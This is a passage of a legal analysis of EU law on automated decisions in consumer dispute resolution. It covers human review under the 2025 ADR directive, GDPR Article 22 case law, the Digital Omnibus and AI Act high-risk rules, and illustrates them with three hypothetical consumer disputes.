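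The right to human review belongs to "the parties", which includes the trader. This is fair in principle, since software can also be wrong in the consumer's favour, but traders may use the right far more often than consumers. A large trader has many disputes and can tell its staff to request a review after every loss, whereas a consumer usually has one dispute and little idea whether the result is normal.

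In an invented example, an ADR entity's software drafts 1,000 outcomes, half favouring consumers and half favouring traders. One in ten outcomes on each side is wrong. Traders request a review of all 500 outcomes they lost, but consumers request a review of only one in ten of theirs. A perfect reviewer would correct all 50 mistakes that hurt traders but only about five of the 50 that hurt consumers. About 45 mistakes would remain, all in traders' favour, even though the software made as many mistakes against traders as against consumers.

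In its preamble, Parliament stressed that the right was for the parties, "in particular consumers", but the final text omits this phrase. A country that wanted to correct the imbalance could make review automatic whenever a software-assisted outcome goes against a consumer. But it could not take the right away from traders without falling below the directive's minimum.

### Who reviews, and by what rules

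The reviewer must meet the standards of Article 6(1) of the 2013 directive, which include the rules on independence that apply to everyone in charge of ADR cases. Parliament had asked for an independent and impartial reviewer, and applying Article 6(1) meets that request while also requiring expertise. The reviewer needs knowledge and skills in resolving consumer disputes and a general understanding of law, including private international law for cross-border disputes. ADR entities must also provide the necessary training.

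None of this requires the reviewer to know how the software works or where it tends to fail, although that knowledge affects what a human reviewer can catch. The article also does not require a second person to do the review. If the case handler who forwarded Tomas's proposal meets the standards of Article 6(1), the entity could ask her to review it. Article 6 protects her independence from Tomas and the shop, but it does not address her reluctance to admit that she missed something the first time.

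Some ADR entities employ decision-makers paid by a single trader. The 2025 directive newly limits these entities to data that is strictly related to the case and that the trader or the consumer has specifically provided. Parliament proposed this limit so that consumers could rely on the entities' independence. The limit should also prevent a program at such an entity from searching the trader's customer records for how often a buyer complains. It is less clear whether the entity may train a program on its own past cases.

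Article 9, on fairness, lets the parties see and comment on the other side's arguments and evidence, and on any expert opinions. It also entitles them to a written statement of the grounds for the outcome, so a €300 proposal with no explanation would not be enough, whether it came from a person or a program. If the grounds were that consumers had won a third of similar cases, Tomas would at least learn that the entity had relied on an average, and could ask the reviewer to look at his photographs.

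Article 9 does not clearly entitle a consumer to see a program's prediction, because the prediction is not the shop's evidence and is not obviously an expert's opinion. The new rule requires the dispute resolution entity to disclose that it uses automated means, but not what they produced in his case. A party could therefore ask for a review without knowing what the software got wrong.

The importance of the review depends partly on Article 10, which covers binding outcomes. A party can refuse a non-binding proposal, so the review is mainly a way to get a better one. A party who specifically accepted a binding procedure should also have known about the software. The right to review is probably most valuable to a trader whom national law binds without such acceptance, since that trader may not have agreed to either the binding result or the software.

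### What the directive leaves open

The directive sets no time limit for requesting or completing a review. The legislators who set the usual 90-day limit in 2013 did not anticipate a second outcome. If the 90 days include the review, an entity that issues its first outcome on day 85 has five days to complete it; otherwise, the review could take months. The directive also does not suspend the first outcome during the review, so a trader might have to pay under a binding decision before the review ends.

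The rule also sets no standard of review. The reviewer might decide the whole case again or only look for obvious mistakes, and the rule does not require new reasons if the result stays the same. It is unclear whether the party who asks for a review can end up worse off. Tomas might ask for more than €300 and get nothing because the reviewer believes the shop. A reviewer who decides the case again should arguably be free to reach that result, but consumers who fear it may not ask for a review.

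Consumers pay at most a nominal fee for the procedure. The better reading seems to be that the review is part of the procedure, in which case an entity cannot charge a consumer €100 for it. Traders have no such protection, so an entity could charge them for each review. A fee would discourage traders from requesting a review after every loss, but a high fee might make the right worthless to a small shop.

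Another problem is the word "outcome", since the right is to a review of "the outcome of the ADR procedure". If software rejects a complaint as frivolous, an entity might argue that no procedure began and that there is no outcome to review. The 2013 directive treats refusals somewhat differently from outcomes, since it gives an entity that refuses a dispute three weeks to explain why.

The argument for including refusals is stronger. Recital 21 expressly includes decisions on whether to take up a dispute in decision-making, in the same paragraph that explains the right to review. If that right excluded refusals, consumers whose complaints no person had read would be notified about the software but could not have a person correct its decision. National legislators could settle the point by writing "outcome or refusal".

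Enforcement is also weak. National authorities must check ADR entities when necessary, for example after well-founded complaints that point to systematic breaches. They can eventually remove an entity from the official list. But a consumer with one unanswered request for review may struggle to show a systematic breach. The directive also does not require entities to publish figures on reviews in their activity reports. Without national rules requiring this, people outside an entity might not find out how many parties asked for a review or how often the reviewer changed the result.

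### Companies' own complaint systems

The right to human review, like the 2013 directive's other guarantees, does not cover a shop's refund form or a marketplace's resolution centre, although software probably decides far more complaints there than at dispute resolution bodies.

The Commission made this choice deliberately. In its 2023 proposal, it acknowledged that many consumers use marketplaces' dispute systems, but it left those systems unregulated and relied on a recommendation. Under the recommendation, in-house systems should meet the quality criteria of the 2013 directive, but marketplaces are not legally required to follow it. The European Parliament wanted the Commission to follow up with a binding regulation on quality requirements for these systems, but the final directive does not include that request.

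One practical reason to start with ADR entities is that authorities already approve and supervise them. But a consumer who gives up after the company's automated refusal never gets to use the right to human review.

### The three disputes under the new rule

Suppose that all three disputes arise after September 2028 and that national law copies the directive without additions.

Ines has no right to a human review of the shop's refusal to refund her €25. She can take the complaint to an ADR entity, but the shop can refuse to take part unless national law or its own contract terms oblige it to. If the entity only accepts claims of at least €50 and its software rejects hers, she can get a review only under the wider reading of "outcome". Even then, the reviewer could only confirm that her claim is below the minimum, unless the software had misread the amount.

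Tomas clearly has the right to human review. The ADR entity's software drafted the proposal of €300, so the entity had to tell him and the shop about the software and the review. He can ask for a person to examine his photographs without having to prove that the case handler ignored them. The shop can ask for a review too, and argue that it owes him nothing. Since the proposal binds neither of them, Tomas can also turn it down and sue for the full €900.

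The rule helps Klara least, although she has the most to lose. The programs that closed her account and rejected her appeal both belong to the marketplace, so Article 5 does not apply to either. As a private seller, she may be able to bring a consumer complaint against the marketplace over its service to her, but the marketplace can decline to take part unless it is obliged to. If it declines and the ADR entity closes the case, no person will have reviewed the closure of her account, and the marketplace will still have her €2,000.

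## When a settlement outcome is an automated decision under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, may help Klara even though the new rule for ADR entities does not. It has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that uses information about identifiable people, including shops and marketplaces. Article 22 restricts which decisions these organisations can leave to software.

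### What counts as an automated decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted this wording in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, software alone produced it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

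The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. On this broad reading, refusing a refund, closing an account and rejecting a complaint are all decisions.

A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. This includes decisions that an employee confirmed without looking at the case, though it is often hard to tell afterwards how closely the employee looked.

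It is less clear whether Article 22 applies only when the software evaluates the person. Recital 71 describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects", such as someone's reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The marketplace's software did that when it classed Klara as a likely fraudster. The program that refused Ines's refund used only a courier's scan, which is a fact about a parcel, so the shop could argue that Article 22 does not apply to her case.

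That argument probably fails. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that processing without profiling counts too. The EU's national data protection authorities took this view in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which include the example of a speeding fine based purely on a camera's measurement. The shop also keeps the order and the refund claim under Ines's name, so they are her personal data.

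Under the same guidelines, a decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal rights or status, or their rights under a contract, for instance by cancelling it. Other effects are significant if they could considerably change a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Although Article 22 describes a right, the Court treats it as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An ADR entity under the 2025 directive can use software in every case and has to provide a review only when a party asks. Under Article 22, an organisation must have a person take the decision unless one of these exceptions applies:

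1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception is the obvious one for refunds, but it covers only decisions that are "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by another effective and less intrusive means. The guidelines also accept that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A marketplace with sixty million claims a year can make the same argument, but it is harder for a shop with 1,000 claims a month, since reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job.

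The exception for decisions authorised by law could cover some fraud checks, which recital 71 mentions as an example. But a general duty to fight fraud is probably not enough, because the law must authorise the automated decision itself and protect the people it affects.

Consent has to be freely given. A marketplace that makes every seller tick a consent box before opening an account will struggle to show that sellers consented freely, since they cannot refuse without giving up the service. Consent is more convincing in blind bidding, where both sides agree to let the program calculate the settlement and can negotiate in the ordinary way instead. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information in a complaint about a medical product.

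An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. Under each exception, therefore, a human need not approve the decision but must review it if the person asks.

The GDPR settles some practical questions that the 2025 directive leaves open. The organisation must normally respond to a request within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. It cannot charge a fee unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Authorities can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating these rights. But the GDPR does not suspend the decision while the request is pending, or specify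 whether the reviewer must decide the whole case again.

### When a score is itself the decision

Software often recommends an outcome to a different organisation, which then acts on it, as in the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

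The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023 that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

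The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but could not provide it, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Two companies could then easily avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. If a lender gave a score little weight next to an applicant's income and savings, the score might not count as a decision. The Court also did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

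### A vendor's refund tool

Suppose an online shop buys a tool that recommends whether to grant each refund, and its employees follow 985 of 1,000 recommendations in one month. That figure suggests strong reliance on the tool but doesn't prove it, because employees who read every claim carefully would also agree with a very good tool most of the time. If the employees spend five seconds on each claim, the tool is almost certainly making the decisions.

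The vendor's role determines who must provide the buyer's safeguards. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. If the vendor only runs the software for the shop, on the shop's data and instructions, the vendor is a processor and the shop is the controller. The shop must then provide a person when a buyer contests the decision, and cannot send the buyer to the vendor instead.

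If the vendor instead pools data from hundreds of shops, rates buyers by how likely they are to abuse refunds, and sells the ratings, it is a controller much like SCHUFA. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing conclude in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that a credit agency engages in automated decision-making when lenders rely heavily on its scores. By the same logic, if shops nearly always follow the refund rating, the rating is an automated decision and the vendor owes the buyer the safeguards.

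The shop probably has these duties as well. The SCHUFA ruling does not relieve a company that acts on a score of its own duties, and a refusal that an employee approves without reviewing is still solely automated. It also makes practical sense for both to be responsible. The vendor can explain and correct the buyer's score, but only the shop can pay the refund, and it may not know why the score was low. Their contract should specify who responds to the buyer and how the shop receives a corrected score.

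A vendor of this kind may have trouble finding an exception, since buyers have no contract with it and may never have heard of it. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the vendor could argue that it can rely on the buyer's contract with the shop. SCHUFA had a similar problem. German law regulated credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough because the law covered the use of scores and not their creation.

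### The right to an explanation

People can contest a decision properly only if they know the reasons for it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this requires.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, she received information, including a score, that showed her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the decision sufficiently. The company provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

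The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

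The CJEU ruled that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

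Such an explanation would be very useful to Ines. The shop might tell her that the program refuses a refund whenever the courier has recorded a delivery, and that she would have received a refund if the delivery scan had been missing. She would then see that nobody had compared the dates. Tomas would want to know that the €300 was based on the success rate in similar cases and that his photographs had not affected the amount.

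The message to Klara about "suspicious activity" would be too vague. The marketplace would have to tell her which of her data led to the closure, perhaps a login from a new phone followed by several sales in one evening. It might object that such details help fraudsters avoid detection, but an organisation that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data has to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this.

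The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. In other cases, people can still get a copy of their personal data, which would give Ines the delivery record but not necessarily the rule the shop applied to it.

In CK's case, the Court did not decide whether €10 a month is enough for Article 22 to apply. The questions from Vienna concerned the explanation, its accuracy and trade secrets, not whether the refusal affected CK significantly. The Court answered them on the assumption that the decision was an automated one under Article 22. At most, the case is weak evidence that a small sum does not rule Article 22 out. The sum also understates the effect on CK, who was refused a phone contract because a company had classed her as unable to pay.

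### Tomas and the proposal he can refuse

In Tomas's dispute, the ADR entity's software drafted the €300 proposal and a case handler forwarded it. If she did not look at the file, the proposal was in substance solely automated. The "draws strongly" test may not apply here, because the Court developed it for cases where one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. But this may not matter much, since either way a court would have to find out whether the case handler contributed anything.

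It is harder to decide whether the proposal has the required effect. Tomas can turn it down and sue for €900, so on one reading it changes nothing until he accepts it, and then his own choice produces the effect.

The opposite reading starts from the SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court looked at what happened in practice even though the credit score did not bind the bank either. If nearly all consumers accept an ADR entity's proposal because they take it for an expert's view or cannot afford to sue, the proposal largely determines what they get. The comparison is imperfect because OQ had no say in the bank's decision, whereas Tomas decides for himself whether to accept the proposal. The first reading therefore seems stronger for an ordinary non-binding proposal that clearly states he can refuse it.

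Some ADR procedures leave less doubt. A decision that binds Tomas has legal effects. In schemes where his acceptance binds the shop, the proposal arguably has legal effects too, because it gives him a right to €300 he did not have before. If software rejects his complaint at the start, he keeps his legal claim but loses access to a free or cheap procedure. That loss may be significant if a lawsuit over a €900 laptop would cost too much.

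If the shop is a company, it cannot rely on Article 22, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. If the software wrongly proposed that the shop pay the full €900, the shop could ask for a review under the 2025 directive but not under the GDPR. This restriction avoids the imbalance that arises when large traders contest every loss and consumers contest few. It also excludes small family companies, although a self-employed trader who sells under her own name is a natural person and may have the same rights as a consumer.

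### Ines and the €25 refund

Software refused Ines's refund without any human involvement, so the only open question is whether the effect on her was serious enough for the refusal to count as an automated decision under the GDPR. She has two ways to argue that it was.

Her better argument is that the refusal has legal effects, which the 2018 guidelines say include effects on a person's rights under a contract. If the late delivery entitles her to money, the automated refusal denied her a contractual right. It should not matter whether the amount is €25 or €2,500, because the GDPR sets no minimum sum for legal effects.

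The shop could reply that the program's refusal only states the shop's position and does not change Ines's rights. If the shop owed her money before the refusal, it still does, and she can take the claim to a court or an ADR entity. The word "similarly" also suggests that Article 22 concerns serious consequences in general, and the guidelines support that reading. A court that agreed would ask whether Ines is significantly affected by losing €25, which most people are not.

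The answer could depend on Ines's circumstances. A sum of €25 may pay for several days' food, and under the guidelines a decision with little effect on most people can seriously affect someone vulnerable. A shop's program can hardly apply such a test in advance if it has no information about the buyer's finances. The effect would also be greater if the software had marked Ines as a refund abuser and refused her later claims for that reason.

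Neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet settles the matter. The shop probably has the better case for a single refund of this size. If so, it doesn't owe Ines a human review or an explanation under the GDPR. The number of buyers makes no difference, because Article 22 concerns the effect on each person. If the same faulty rule refuses 10,000 refunds of €25, the shop wrongly keeps €250,000, but no buyer is worse off than Ines.

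### Klara and the closed account

Klara's case meets all the conditions. One program closed her account and another rejected her appeal, so no person was involved. The closure ended or suspended her contract with the marketplace and cut her off from €2,000 that she needed for rent, which makes the effect both legal and significant. Her case meets the conditions even if the marketplace's employees wrote the fraud rules and regularly check samples of closed accounts, because neither means that anyone considered her case.

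The parties would mainly dispute the exceptions. The marketplace could argue that it needs automated fraud detection to perform its contracts, because a thief who has taken over an account can empty it within minutes. This is a good reason to let software freeze withdrawals immediately, but not to let it close the account permanently, since an employee could review the case the next day while the money stays where it is. A court might therefore accept the freeze as necessary and reject the closure.

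Even if an exception covers both, Klara has the right to human intervention. An appeal to a second program does not satisfy that right. She could complain to a data protection authority, which can order the marketplace to comply, or sue the marketplace and claim compensation for any harm. She still may not get the €2,000, because a person who reviews the case properly may also conclude that the account was fraudulent.

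Klara therefore has the strongest claim under the GDPR, although the 2025 directive helps her least. Ines may have no right under either law to human review of the shop's refusal.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the article's opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take such decisions only under listed conditions. These would be the existing exceptions, with the addition that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

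EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also criticises the Commission for moving away from a general ban. Read literally, the reordered rule changes little, because a law that allows something only in certain cases still forbids it in all others. But the reordering could matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

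The addition about contracts would affect refunds more. Under the 2018 guidelines, a shop has to justify leaving the decision to software. Under the Commission's text, it would be enough that the contract requires a decision, and a shop can hardly perform its sales contracts without deciding on refunds. The shop with 1,000 claims a month could let software decide all of them, even if it had an employee free to read them. For refund decisions serious enough to fall under Article 22, the change would in practice replace human approval with human review afterwards, if the buyer asks for it.

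Business groups told governments that this was a step in the right direction, because companies need to know that they may automate a decision that a person could also take. They have a point, since a person could in theory take almost any decision about a contract, and a very strict test of necessity would leave the exception with almost nothing to cover. But the Commission's solution goes so far the other way that it is hard to think of a refund decision the exception would not cover.

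The Commission's addition conflicts with the data protection authorities' guidelines, under which the availability of a less intrusive method is a reason to find that an automated decision is not necessary. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the whole proposal on 11 February 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

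The Council soon moved away from the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called this and similar deletions an important step in the right direction. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised draft from May included a recital on people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. This recital is close to current law.

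The Council's changes disappointed supporters of the reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council had moved much of what remained of the GDPR reforms from the binding articles into recitals and regulators' guidance. In late June the Council took the package off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the industry association AAVIT, reports that AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies across Europe, welcomed the delay.

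The Council agreed on its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) summarise changes on pseudonymised data, scientific research and excessive requests, among other things. Neither mentions automated decisions, which suggests that the Council did not adopt a major rewrite of Article 22, but a summary can easily omit a single phrase like the one about contracts. The Council will negotiate from the adopted text, document 14756/26.

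The change concerning excessive requests could also affect people who contest automated decisions. The mandate would make it easier for organisations to handle unfounded or excessive requests, and the GDPR's rules on such requests also apply to Article 22. A marketplace that receives thousands of nearly identical requests for human intervention, perhaps written with AI, might try to refuse them as unfounded or excessive. They would not be unfounded just because they looked alike, since one faulty rule can produce the same wrong decision for thousands of people.

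Most of the public criticism in October concerned a different clause, Article 88bis, on using personal data for AI. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) describes how the Council kept this clause in February, demoted it to a recital in May and restored it in September. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy organisation, warns that the clause would let AI companies use people's data almost without limits. But it would not by itself allow more automated decisions. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU required such decisions to satisfy Article 22 as well as the GDPR's general conditions for using data. A marketplace with a legal basis for processing Klara's data with an AI system would still need an Article 22 exception before letting the system close her account.

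The Council cannot change the GDPR without the European Parliament, which has yet to adopt a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027, although the EU's heads of government had wanted agreement on simplifying EU law by the end of 2026. *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (The Paypers, 2026) reports noyb's assessment that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, centre-left members have defended the current law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. The Commission's version of Article 22 could therefore return in the negotiations even if the Council has dropped it. Until a new law applies, a company that lets software make a significant decision about a customer has to justify doing so under the current wording.

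## When dispute resolution software is high-risk under the AI Act

While the GDPR applies to decisions about particular people, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies mainly to the software. It places duties on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III.

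Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), but doesn't define that phrase. Under Recital 61 in the preamble, ADR software is high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest interpretation of this wording. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for guidelines. They do not bind courts. Their practical examples for point 8(a) concern courts, so ADR bodies have to work out their own position from those examples.

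### Whether the program is AI

An AI system infers from its input how to produce output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the full definition in Article 3. Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The program that refused Ines's refund because it found a delivery scan is therefore not AI, and neither is one that rejects every claim below €50. Simple blind bidding is also outside the Act, since comparing two figures and calculating the midpoint involves no inference.

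A program built on hand-written rules may still fall under the Act. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lists expert and knowledge-based systems among types of AI. A program that applies several hundred rules of consumer law to reach a conclusion about Tomas's laptop may therefore count as AI, even though nobody trained it on past cases. The boundary is unclear, and vendors have a reason to describe their products as plain rules to avoid the Act.

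### What the program is for

Classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A dispute resolution system falls under point 8(a) only if it is meant for an ADR body. The European Commission's list of ADR bodies includes arbitration institutions, mediation centres and many other impartial bodies, as well as the approved entities that handle consumer disputes. A shop deciding on its own refunds is clearly not impartial. A marketplace deciding between a buyer and a seller is a harder case because the list is open-ended. The better reading probably excludes the marketplace, since it earns money from the sellers whose disputes it decides.

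Point 8(a) also does not cover tools for the parties and their lawyers. For example, the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator gives one party a preview of a decision, so it would not be high-risk under that point if it were available in the EU. The association's AI Arbitrator almost certainly would be, because it drafts binding awards.

A case handler who pastes a file into a general-purpose chatbot and asks who should win may be using it for a purpose its maker never intended. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small ADR entity could then be responsible for the risk management and technical documentation of a model it cannot inspect.

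The software must also assist with the facts or the law in a way that matters to the decision. A search engine that finds judgments by keyword does not qualify, but a program that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents does. Software that only transcribes a hearing does not qualify either, because transcription is a technical task, but it could qualify if it also selects the key arguments.

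The Commission also excludes software that builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it. This exclusion may be too broad, because a mistake in organising a file could decide the case. For example, the American Arbitration Association's case overview could wrongly indicate that a claimant had filed no position statement.

### Whether the outcome has legal effects

This condition excludes much of consumer ADR. In the European Commission's view, software is not high-risk if the procedure ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. Arbitration awards have legal effects because they generally bind the parties and courts can enforce them. An outcome that binds only one side, such as the trader, also meets the condition. Whether a particular scheme's decisions are binding depends on national law, and the same body may run both binding and non-binding procedures.

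The condition appears only in the recital, but it fits the text of Annex III fairly well, because point 8(a) refers to uses similar to those in courts, and courts issue binding decisions. Someone could still argue that point 8(a) covers all ADR software, since the Annex itself doesn't include the condition.

Settlements are harder to classify. When two parties accept a proposal, they normally form a contract that changes what each owes the other. But the Commission treats voluntary agreements as having no legal effects, presumably because the procedure itself binds nobody. It also notes that parties to a mediation can have their agreement made enforceable, like a judgment. They might not decide to do this until the end of the mediation, but the provider has to classify the software before anyone uses it.

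A vendor that sells one drafting tool in several countries can treat it as high-risk everywhere, or state in the instructions that ADR bodies must not use it in binding procedures. A body that ignored this instruction could become the provider under Article 25.

### The exception for minor tasks

Software that falls under point 8(a) can still avoid high-risk status through Article 6(3), if it does not materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

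- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by correcting the style of a decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the file.

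The provider decides whether the exception applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission wants the exception read narrowly. In one of its examples, software that sorts new court claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, qualifies for the exception. The software can add only technical checks without losing it. If the software also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it no longer qualifies, even if court staff later review the recommendation.

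In another example, software for repetitive cases that only extracts the facts and groups similar claims is exempt because its work is preparatory. If it also finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the new decision, the whole system is high-risk. A vendor cannot avoid this by selling the parts as separate modules, because the Commission assesses their combined effect.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. Under Article 22 GDPR, a decision with meaningful human involvement is not solely automated. But the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a provider cannot avoid the category by adding it. The software's classification would be the same even if Tomas's case handler read his whole file.

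A system covered by Annex III cannot use the exception if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, behaviour or other personal aspects. For example, AI software that sorts complaints by subject for an ADR entity with binding outcomes is probably exempt, but it is high-risk if it also rates how trustworthy each consumer is. Profiling does not make a system high-risk if Annex III does not cover it.

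### How the classification compares with the right to review

The AI Act and the 2025 ADR directive cover different software. The table shows how both apply to an ADR entity whose outcomes bind at least one side. The answers are interpretations based partly on the Commission's examples for courts.

| What the software does | High-risk under the AI Act? | Human review on request under the 2025 directive? |
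|---|---|---|
| Rejects claims below a fixed sum | No, not AI | Yes, if a refusal counts as an outcome |
| Sorts complaints by subject | No, exempt | Probably not |
| Recommends refusing a complaint as frivolous | Yes | Yes, if a refusal counts as an outcome |
| Transcribes a hearing | No, technical | Doubtful |
| Selects the parties' key arguments | Probably | Often |
| Drafts the decision | Yes | Yes |
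| Compares secret bids and calculates the midpoint | No, not AI | Yes |

In a procedure that binds nobody, every answer in the middle column becomes "no", while those in the right-hand column stay the same.

Some software falls under both the AI Act and the directive. If Kaztaridou were right that the directive's duty of notice covers only automated means that are not high-risk, that duty would not apply to the software with the most influence on binding decisions.

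However, the adopted directive has no such limit. The AI Act does not displace the duty, since its Article 2(9) leaves other EU rules on consumer protection unaffected. The European Commission also concludes in its guidelines that the directive's safeguards apply in parallel with the Act.

Whether the directive's duty of notice applies to high-risk software matters most to traders. The AI Act also requires notice of high-risk systems, but only to natural persons, so a shop that is a company would have no right to notice if the directive's duty did not apply.

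### What high-risk status requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. For software that drafts decisions, this might mean linking each factual statement to the document that supports it and making a draft as easy to reject as to approve.

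Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the ADR entity, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A case handler who needs a manager's permission to depart from the software's draft arguably lacks that authority. The entity must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell the people concerned that it is using a high-risk system.

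Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so for solely automated decisions the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence. Article 86 is most useful when a human decision-maker used the software, because the GDPR does not guarantee an explanation of the software's logic in that case.

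None of these articles gives a party the right to have a person review their case. Suppose an ADR entity's software drafts 1,000 binding decisions a year, and a trained overseer reads a random sample of 50 and corrects five. If the sample is typical, about 95 of the other 950 are also wrong. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require her to read those 950, and a party who lost one of them cannot use the AI Act to make her read it.

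Unlike individual review, oversight can protect future parties whether or not they would have complained. An overseer who finds one error in ten drafts can stop the system and have the fault repaired. However, the repair does not reopen old cases. A party can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it supervises AI systems and does not decide what a shop owes a customer.

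Recital 61 is stricter about courts, where final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". This comes close to requiring human approval, but it concerns judges and appears only in the preamble. An ADR entity that wants to be safe would have a person decide every case with a binding outcome, although the articles do not clearly require it.

### The postponement to December 2027

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to dispute resolution software. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators' reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date also applies to the classification rules in Article 6.

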